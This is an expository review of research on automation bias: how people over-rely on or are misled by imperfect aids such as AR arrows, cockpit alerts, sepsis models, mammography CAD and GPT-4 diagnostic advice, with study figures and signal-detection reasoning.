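Warden and colleagues tested how a wrong arrow affects visual search. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room. They searched among 48 objects placed around them, all built from coloured toy blocks and many of them very similar. On each trial, a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it, either without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked its position, or an icon that kept its picture in view.

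The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on 2 of every 12 trials (83 percent reliable) for the other half. The researchers had warned the second group that the cues might be wrong. On the two trials with wrong cues, the object in the picture was not in the room, and the arrow or map led to a look-alike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present".

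| Cue | Correct answers when the cue was right | Correct answers when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89 percent | 13 percent |
| Icon | 80 percent | 43 percent |

Without a cue, students answered correctly about 65 percent of the time. The arrow saved them about 10 seconds per search, while the icon made them slower than no cue. When the cues were wrong, the map lowered accuracy by almost the same amount as the arrow. The most helpful cue was also the one that most readily led people into commission errors. An earlier study of soldiers, which Warden and colleagues cite, found a similar trade-off. An arrow in a headset helped more than a hand-held display when it was right and misled more when it was wrong.

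The response times give some evidence about search that accuracy alone could not. Students who accepted a wrong arrow took about 11 seconds, about as long as they took with a right one. Those who rejected it took about 41 seconds. At the researchers' estimate of 0.4 seconds per object, checking all 48 objects takes about 19 seconds, so the extra half-minute was long enough to search the whole room. This fits the idea that most students barely checked the arrow. But the 28 students saw only two wrong arrows each, for a total of 56 trials, and the 41-second average comes from about seven of those.

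The comparison between the arrow and the icon is uneven. A wrong arrow led people to the look-alike, which they had to compare with a fading memory of the picture. On the same kind of trial, the icon gave no false location and still showed the true target accurately, so people could compare the look-alike with a picture in front of them. Part of the icon's advantage probably comes from having the raw data at hand for this comparison, not from a weaker pull on attention. A designer could test this by showing the arrow and the picture together.

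The students' overall score makes it harder to call them complacent. With 10 right arrows and 2 wrong ones in every 12, they were correct about 76 percent of the time, based on the figures in the table. They scored 65 percent without a cue, but a student who always selected what the arrow pointed to would have scored 83 percent. The students gained about 2 points by catching wrong arrows and lost about 9 by answering wrongly when the arrow was right. Students with perfect cues also made mistakes, averaging 92 percent with the arrow. If the students with unreliable cues had checked more often but no more accurately, their scores might have fallen further, although a soldier choosing a target has good reason to accept missing some targets if it means fewer attacks on the wrong one.

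In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) then combined two location cues, one giving the general direction and one marking the target itself. The pair helped most when the target lay outside the headset's narrow field of view, but people followed wrong cues slightly more often with two cues than with one. There was also a trend towards missing an important target that had no cue, which is consistent with the nuclear-device result but doesn't firmly confirm it.

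The table above suggests that, if students had treated every arrow the same way whatever its reliability, the arrows would have stopped improving their accuracy once fewer than roughly 68 percent were correct. Galster and his co-authors found a benefit at 50 percent. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one difference that probably matters a great deal is how closely the wrongly marked objects resembled the target. A searcher can dismiss a marked object at a glance if it is plainly not the target, but may accept a convincing look-alike and end the search with the wrong answer. Machine-vision systems tend to confuse things that look alike, so their wrong cues are more likely to mislead searchers in this way.

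## Warnings that miss events or sound falsely

When an arrow in a headset points to an object, the searcher must still judge what the object is. A warning system automates that judgment too. A fire detector, for instance, combines sensor readings to indicate that an engine is burning, which is information analysis in the four-stage model. If the warning also includes instructions for the pilot on what to do about the fire, it automates the decision. Such a system can miss a real event or sound when nothing is wrong.

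### A fire that was not there

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, used a simulator to test pilots of aircraft with computer-screen instruments, giving them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the flights, which ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco on displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the engine-alerting system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

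The pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A crew member who tells an accident inquiry that he checked may therefore be sincere but wrong. This could have been true of the chief officer of the Royal Majesty, who testified that he had compared the GPS with Loran-C.

The experiment could not show whether pilots would have done better without the alerting system. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick studied that question by testing students, in what Aviation Today called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

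### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

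| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Caught the six events the aid did not announce | 59 percent | 97 percent |
| Responded correctly to the 88 events the aid got right | 94 percent | 82 percent |
| Responded correctly to all 100 events | 89 percent | 84 percent |
| Followed the six wrong directives | 65 percent | no directives |

Skitka's discussion puts the share of unannounced events caught at 65 percent, but her average of 2.44 misses in six works out to 59 percent. The figure for wrong directives is a share of directives, not of people. One student followed none of the six, and about a quarter of the students followed all of them.

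The students with the aid did better overall, as the people with the better gauge monitor probably did in 1993. But they averaged 88.7 correct events, barely more than the 88 they would have got right by always following the aid. They caught some of the aid's mistakes but made nearly as many of their own on events it had handled correctly.

Students without the aid responded to 97 percent of the six critical events but answered only 82 percent of the ordinary ones correctly, although nothing on their screens set the two kinds apart. The scoring probably explains part of this gap, since any response to a critical event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button. The comparison between 59 and 97 percent is still fair, because the same rule applied to both groups. The conclusion that wrong directives did more harm than silence is less safe, because the lenient rule applied only to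 the unannounced events and the students without the aid provide no baseline for the directives.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They were just as pessimistic about its directives. Students who thought wrong directives were more frequent made fewer commission errors (r = −.44). But the group as a whole considered the aid fairly unreliable and still followed most of its wrong directives, with accurate gauges on the same screen.

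### Why people go along with a warning

Skitka offers three main explanations. People save effort where they can, and accepting a message takes less effort than scanning gauges. They may also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. Or they may share responsibility with it, as they would with a colleague, and make less effort themselves, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

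The students' questionnaire answers support the idea of shared responsibility. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

Skitka tested the authority explanation more directly by giving students the computer's report and the gauge readings together. If people defer to the computer, they should side with it even when they know what the gauges show. Two hundred students read about a conflict between the computer and the gauges in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant. In the aircraft version, which Skitka modelled on an earlier simulator study of an electronic checklist, the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices, in which the stated reliabilities of the computer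 and gauges varied. In one, for example, the computer was right 50 percent of the time and the gauges 80 percent.

On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages for the three versions were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the aircraft version, the students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong directive in the simulator usually have not looked at the gauges, rather than having looked and overruled them.

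This is reasonable evidence against the strongest version of the authority explanation, in which people see contrary readings and dismiss them. But deference could also be why someone doesn't look at the readings at all. The students didn't have to hold a joystick or find gauges, and they knew the exact reliability of each source, which a pilot rarely does. Aviation Today adds self-doubt as a possible explanation, since a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong.

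The car and power-plant versions suggest a further cause, unrelated to computers. When one source indicated a need for action and the other indicated that all was well, people leaned towards action. In the power-plant version, they favoured the computer when it indicated a shutdown (0.36) and the gauges when those did (−0.38). Warnings nearly always indicate a need for action, so this preference favours them over normal gauge readings. The preference can be sensible, although Skitka treats it as a bias. Shutting down a reactor on a doubtful alarm cuts off some people's electricity, while ignoring a true one could release radioactivity. In the car version, the preference for stopping the car disappeared when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood.

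### Trying to make people check

Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect on performance when they held their pilots accountable, which should have helped if people slacken because they feel less responsible. In a later look at the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. An airline can't do much with this correlation, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and trying to create the feeling had no significant effect.

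Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, using the same tasks and the same kind of aid, and the pairs were no better at catching events that the aid failed to announce. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six such events, or 31 percent. If two people each miss 31 percent and watch independently, they should both miss the same event about 10 percent of the time, or roughly 0.6 events in six. With 96 crews, an improvement of that size would have been hard to overlook.

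This result may be partly because the second student was busy with multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs also had no flying experience and did not use the routines real crews follow to call out and confirm readings. A companion study at NASA found the same errors in two-person crews of trained pilots, but it did not include pilots flying alone for comparison.

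In the same experiment, Skitka varied the instructions. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed |
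|---|---|
| You can check | 64 percent |
| You must check | 55 percent |
| You must check, with an explanation of the errors | 43 percent |

Only the explanation made a significant difference. The prompt to verify had no effect, presumably because it appeared with both right and wrong directives and so didn't indicate when checking was needed. The Toronto participants who improved their monitoring of the gauges had learned when their monitor was likely to fail, which is much more useful to know.

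The explanation did not reduce omission errors. A directive gives people an occasion to check, and one look at the right gauge shows whether it is correct. Catching an event that the aid has not announced requires regular scanning without a prompt, and a warning about human weakness apparently doesn't keep people scanning for long. Even with the explanation, students followed more than two in five wrong directives.

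### Where to set the threshold

Designers can also change the warning itself, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, treats the sensor's output as a number that varies by chance. Readings are higher on average during fires than during normal running, but the two ranges overlap, so with any alarm threshold, some fires will fall below it and some harmless readings above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fires but causes more false alarms. Reducing both errors requires better detection, usually measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average reading during an event and the average without one, in standard deviations.

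When events are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects 99 percent of events but also sounds on 1 percent of checks without one. In 100,000 checks there are 100 events, and the alarm detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 percent, are true, although the alarm is right on 99 percent of all checks.

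The table shows what happens if the designer moves the threshold without changing the sensor. It assumes that readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, which gives this sensor a d′ of about 4.7.

| Threshold | Events caught out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 94 | 100 | 49 percent |
| Middle | 99 | 999 | 9 percent |
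| Low | 99.9 | about 5,900 | 2 percent |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches five more events and adds 900 false alarms. Lowering it from middle to low catches about one more event and adds 4,900 false alarms. The second change could still be worthwhile if a missed event means a crash and a false alarm takes only a glance to check, provided that the crew keeps responding to alarms in the same way after many false ones.

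### What each kind of error does to the operator

Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms and misses change people's behaviour in different ways. False alarms reduce compliance, so people answer alarms late or ignore them. When a system misses events, people rely on it less. They stop treating silence as a sign of safety and watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention from their other work. If the effects are independent, someone who hears many false alarms should still relax while the system is silent. That would be sensible, because an alarm with a low threshold sounds often but seldom misses an event.

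Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To spot a failure, they had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with an allowed range that changed every 30 seconds. Failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group worked without an aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right in 60 percent of trials. One of these alerts caught every failure but sounded falsely in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

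Both unreliable alerts did more harm than good. Students tracked the ball worse with either one than with no aid. The alert prone to false alarms also made them worse at telling failures from normal readings (d′ of 2.04, against 3.03 without an aid). With the miss-prone alert, d′ fell to 2.61, but the decline was not statistically significant.

The students whose alert announced only one failure in five caught 95 percent of the failures it missed, while the 1993 participants with a monitor of constant reliability caught about 33 percent. The students had no reason to rely on such an alert, so they watched the gauge themselves, and their tracking suffered. Complacency seems to need an aid that is right often enough for people to stop checking it.

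The false alarms taught students to ignore some alerts, but students still accepted 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones, so many of their mistakes were commission errors. False alarms also appeared to damage reliance. When the alert was silent and nothing was wrong, these students tracked the ball worse than those with the perfect alert, as if they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, since misses damaged only reliance while false alarms damaged both.

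Another explanation is possible. The false-alarm group heard an alert in 72 of its 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. People who expect an alert nearly every time and know the gauge takes effort to read might start reading it early. That would hurt their tracking even if they trusted the alert to sound when it should.

Drone simulations avoid this problem because the pilots met only a few automation errors. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, pilots steered a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges with the help of an alert. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary of the results, frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. The statistical support was weak because each pilot met so few errors, but the effect was in the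 same direction. The two effects therefore probably overlap, though nobody has measured well by how much.

Designers should not assume that misses are always preferable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that miss-prone alerts hurt performance, while a system with four false alarms for every miss helped people who were doing two tasks at once. The results may disagree partly because some alarms were harder to check than others. In the 2006 experiment, each false alarm sent people to a gauge that required mental arithmetic, so checking it took much more than a glance.

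### Does an aid stop helping below 70 percent?

Designers want to know the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled earlier experiments and put it at about 70 percent. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe this method and try to improve on it in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

By their count, Wickens and Dixon used 35 comparisons from 16 studies. Each comparison set people with an imperfect aid against people with none, and everyone could see the raw data. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if the aid helped significantly, −1 if it hurt and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63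 to 77 percent. (The estimate sometimes appears with a standard error of ±14 percent, but that interval is only 14 points wide from end to end.)

These scores discard a lot of information. A tiny benefit in a large study counts the same as a huge one, and a large benefit in a small study can count as nothing. Rein and colleagues instead used Cohen's d, the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. They dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison, added newer ones and ended with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their best-fitting line was

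d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which predicts a benefit of about 1.05 standard deviations at 80 percent reliability and a loss of about 0.37 at 60 percent. It crosses zero at 65 percent. That is close to the first estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

The estimate depends even more heavily on who did the experiments. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and without them the data contain no crossover. Both came from Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues. One was the published version of the 2006 experiment with the hard-to-read gauge, and the other was a drone simulation.

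In both studies, people were doing several tasks at once. In every experiment where the aided task was the only one, the aid helped. One visual search aid that was right 67 percent of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations. Another also helped a great deal, although it was 75 percent reliable and only 23 percent of its alarms were true. The alert in the 2006 experiment did far more harm, even though 56 percent of its alarms were true. People with only one task have time to check a doubtful cue, but someone who is also using a joystick and reading a difficult gauge has to neglect something to do so. Wickens and Dixon also reported that reliability matters more when workload is high, and these results suggest that a single reliability threshold for all workloads makes little sense.

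An aid that is right only 60 percent of the time can do little to improve a person's accuracy in a yes-or-no task. If the person and the aid make independent errors, the best possible combination of their judgments has a d′ equal to the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Suppose events occur half the time and a person working alone is right on 75 percent of trials, a d′ of about 1.35. A 60 percent aid has a d′ of about 0.5, so using it perfectly would raise the person's accuracy only to about 76 percent. An 85 percent aid could raise it to about 89 percent.

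In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were right 60, 85 and 96 percent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved people's ability to detect signals. They note that in other recent studies, people with an aid fell well short of the best possible performance.

In the dual-task study, the researchers put the threshold at around 75 percent and warned that people may keep relying on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore its advice. The threshold should also depend on the person. An aid that is 70 percent reliable can help someone who is right 60 percent of the time much more than someone who is right 95 percent of the time.

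Rein and colleagues met a further difficulty when they applied their estimate to Conflict Probe, a US air traffic control tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false or needless alerts. Its reliability was above 72 percent, the top of the confidence interval, when the analysis included a large set of aircraft pairs that the tool had correctly not flagged, but below 39 percent, the bottom of the interval, when those pairs were left out.

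## Doctors working with AI advice

Some software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Like the fire warning, it automates information analysis. The doctor can still see the whole image and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Medicine also has large randomised trials on real cases, which research on pilots mostly lacks.

People arguing about medical AI often merge three questions: whether doctors are more accurate on average with AI, whether wrong advice makes them less accurate than they would be alone, and whether their unaided skill declines after long use. The answer to all three could be yes, and each requires a different comparison. For average accuracy, researchers compare aided and unaided doctors on ordinary cases. To measure the harm from wrong advice, they need to compare aided and unaided readings of cases the AI gets wrong. To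 detect a loss of skill, they need to compare doctors' unaided performance before and after they have used AI.

### Cancers the computer left unmarked

In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues tested how wrong computer prompts affect the detection of breast cancer. Twenty readers from British breast screening judged 60 cases with prompts, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. Half the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software got wrong. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, unaided readers detected 46 percent of cases and readers with prompts detected 21 percent. When it had marked the wrong place, the figures were 66 and 53 percent. A misplaced mark probably did less harm because readers only had to decide whether to recall the woman, and any mark was a reason to recall her.

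The prompts were meant to draw attention to spots a reader might overlook, but readers apparently also took the absence of a prompt as a sign that a case was healthy. This is partly reasonable. If an aid prompts on 90 percent of cancers and falsely on half of healthy cases, a healthy case is five times as likely as a cancer to have no prompt, so the absence of one should lower a reader's suspicion. The inference fails when a test set contains an unusual number of the aid's misses. It is also weaker for faint shadows, because an aid is most likely to miss faint cancers.

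When a warning system is inaccurate, a doctor can infer very little from the absence of a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it gave no warning for 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and 83 percent of those without it. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model before anyone tested it independently. Staff who see one patient at a time are unlikely to work out these rates themselves.

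*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study, repeated the mammography comparison with current AI. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small, but it compared each reader's results with and without AI, which Alberdi's design did not allow. In both studies, readers with an aid found roughly half as many of the cancers the aid missed as unaided readers did.

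AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. Correct prompts did not change where they looked. Because the readers could not know which prompts were correct, they probably always looked more at marked areas and less elsewhere, which mattered only when the cancer was elsewhere. RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that publishes *Radiology*, describes another eye-tracking study in which AI improved detection and helped radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas. The same shift in attention may explain that improvement.

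Prompts can affect judgment as well as search. In one experiment in Kunar and Watson's (2023) *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who had found a cancerous mass were more likely to mistake it for a benign one when the prompt was wrong. The effect has appeared in some of the laboratory's experiments but not in all. The space-station experiments examine more closely people who look at contradictory information but fail to take it in.

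### Wrong categories and false findings

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested more explicit advice by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, though the experimenters had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

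| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have rated 70 percent of the last 40 images correctly. Based on the rates in the table, the three groups rated about 62, 64 and 71 percent correctly, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as they would have by accepting every suggestion.

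Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so these figures don't measure how far wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent correctly on their own, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40, but if they would have rated 40 percent correctly, right suggestions added about 40 points and wrong ones took away about 20. Wrong suggestions were also much more common in the experiment than in real use.

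In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), both with and without AI. The AI falsely reported an aneurysm on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

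According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the experienced readers in the eye-tracking study also handled false marks well but missed many unmarked cancers. Experience therefore seems to protect doctors better against false findings than against cancers the AI fails to mark. An expert can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but an unmarked cancer could be anywhere in the image. Similarly, explaining automation errors to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Dratsch's experts may have done worse because a suggested category is the judgment itself and can't be checked by inspecting a single spot on the image.

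In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. There is also other evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy well below the baseline.

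### Average accuracy in screening

The best evidence on average accuracy comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, the AI scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious spots. Two radiologists read the riskiest examinations, and one read the rest. The table gives Sánchez's figures, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

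| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent (76.4–84.2) | 73.8 percent (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

In a cancer screening trial, radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers with AI than without it (confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The best check on complacency is the rate of cancers found between screenings, which should have risen if radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI had not flagged them. That rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial tested the whole screening process,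 including the sorting of scans by risk, so it can't show how much the AI's marks on the scans contributed on their own. It also did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

These results are compatible with the laboratory findings, because test sets contain far more cancers and AI errors than real screening. Half of the cases in Alberdi's study were cancers, as were half of those in a similar study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). In MASAI, fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer. Suppose 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers. If readers' sensitivity to the missed cancers falls from 71 to 39 percent, as in the eye-tracking study, they overlook about one extra cancer for every 4,000 women screened. AI-supported screening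 in MASAI found between five and six more cancers per 4,000 women. Readers can therefore do much worse on the AI's errors and still find more cancers overall.

It is less clear how strongly radiologists at work are affected when the AI marks nothing. In a laboratory study, a radiologist who knows that half the images contain cancer will probably search hard and may quickly notice the AI's mistakes. In the example above, a radiologist would meet a cancer missed by the AI once in 1,250 women and might never learn of it, so experience would give them little reason to doubt the AI. Both differences suggest that laboratory studies understate the effect. But mistakes in a study harm no patients, so readers may take less care. *The message matters* (2024), a study of searches in which cancers are rare, describes the same over-reliance, with people missing more cancers when an aid fails to mark them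 than when they have no aid. The effect therefore probably occurs in screening too, but its size is uncertain.

AI advice has given less consistent results in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The usual measure, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 trials that found an average gain of 8.1 percentage points. But many observational studies of everyday practice have found no benefit.

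### Advice from language models

A large language model such as ChatGPT can suggest a diagnosis and give reasons for it, which is a much higher level of analysis than marking an image. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Some physicians could use only their usual reference sources, while others could also use GPT-4. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

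The physicians gained little from GPT-4's advice, even though it outscored them. Sánchez's untested hypothesis is that diagnoses are hard to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Newer models are far stronger than GPT-4, but the small gain from GPT-4 suggests that a better model won't necessarily solve this problem. How doctors use the advice may matter more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have AI training or a workflow built around collaboration.

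*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of errors in AI advice. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, were given six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower.

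In a newsletter, Patel puts the gap at 14 percentage points and attributes it to AI exposure. But the comparison group also had AI advice, all of it correct, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. As with Dratsch's radiologists, the result shows that physicians followed wrong advice, but not how far their performance fell below its unaided level. It also doesn't show that the course was useless, because the study had no untrained physicians for comparison.

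One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied a model's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests, treatment or the other areas examined. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence on whether doctors followed the chatbot's rare errors, because they could have done so without changing the general character of the notes.

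### Reading order, explanations and displayed confidence

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have doctors search before they see any prompts. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) reports experiments in which people who searched first missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the prompts from the start, with no increase in false alarms. Searching first also worked better than letting people choose whether to see the prompts. Other researchers had worried that readers would search carelessly if they knew prompts would follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which detection fell when readers expected AI support, so this may still happen in some settings.

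When the prompts were correct, however, people who had searched first missed 11 percent of cancers, compared with 6 percent for people who saw the prompts from the start. Those who searched first may have been reluctant to change a decision they had already made.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the aid's accuracy. Suppose that searching first lowers sensitivity by 5 points when the aid is right and, when the aid is wrong, restores the 32 points that readers in the eye-tracking study lost. The table applies these figures to 100 cancers.

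| Cancers the aid marks correctly | Extra cancers found by searching first | Extra cancers missed by searching first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 95 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

The two orders give equal results when the aid marks about 86 percent of cancers. This threshold is only illustrative because it combines figures from two different experiments. Still, it shows why a rule that helps with a mediocre aid could do harm with an excellent one.

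Explanations are another proposed safeguard. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the rationale that a doctor who knows why a model favours a diagnosis can check its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. A language model can write a fluent explanation even for a wrong diagnosis. Sánchez adds that, for image systems, software often produces the explanation after the prediction, as an approximation that may not reflect how the system reached its answer. An explanation is most likely to help if it includes facts that the doctor can check against the patient's record.

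Researchers have also tried to tell doctors when to doubt AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes an intervention that gives physicians the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal is the more promising part because it could show doctors which cases to check, unlike Skitka's constant prompt to verify.

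A confidence signal works only if confidence is lower when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 cases wrong, and shows low confidence on 15 of those 20 and on 10 of the 80 it gets right. A doctor who checks only the low-confidence cases examines 25 instead of 100 and has a chance to catch 15 of the 20 errors. But the other five errors are shown with high confidence, which could make the doctor even less likely to question them.

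### Unaided skill after using AI

Budzyń and colleagues studied unaided performance at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

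The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could have lowered the detection rate. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether examinations had become more hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

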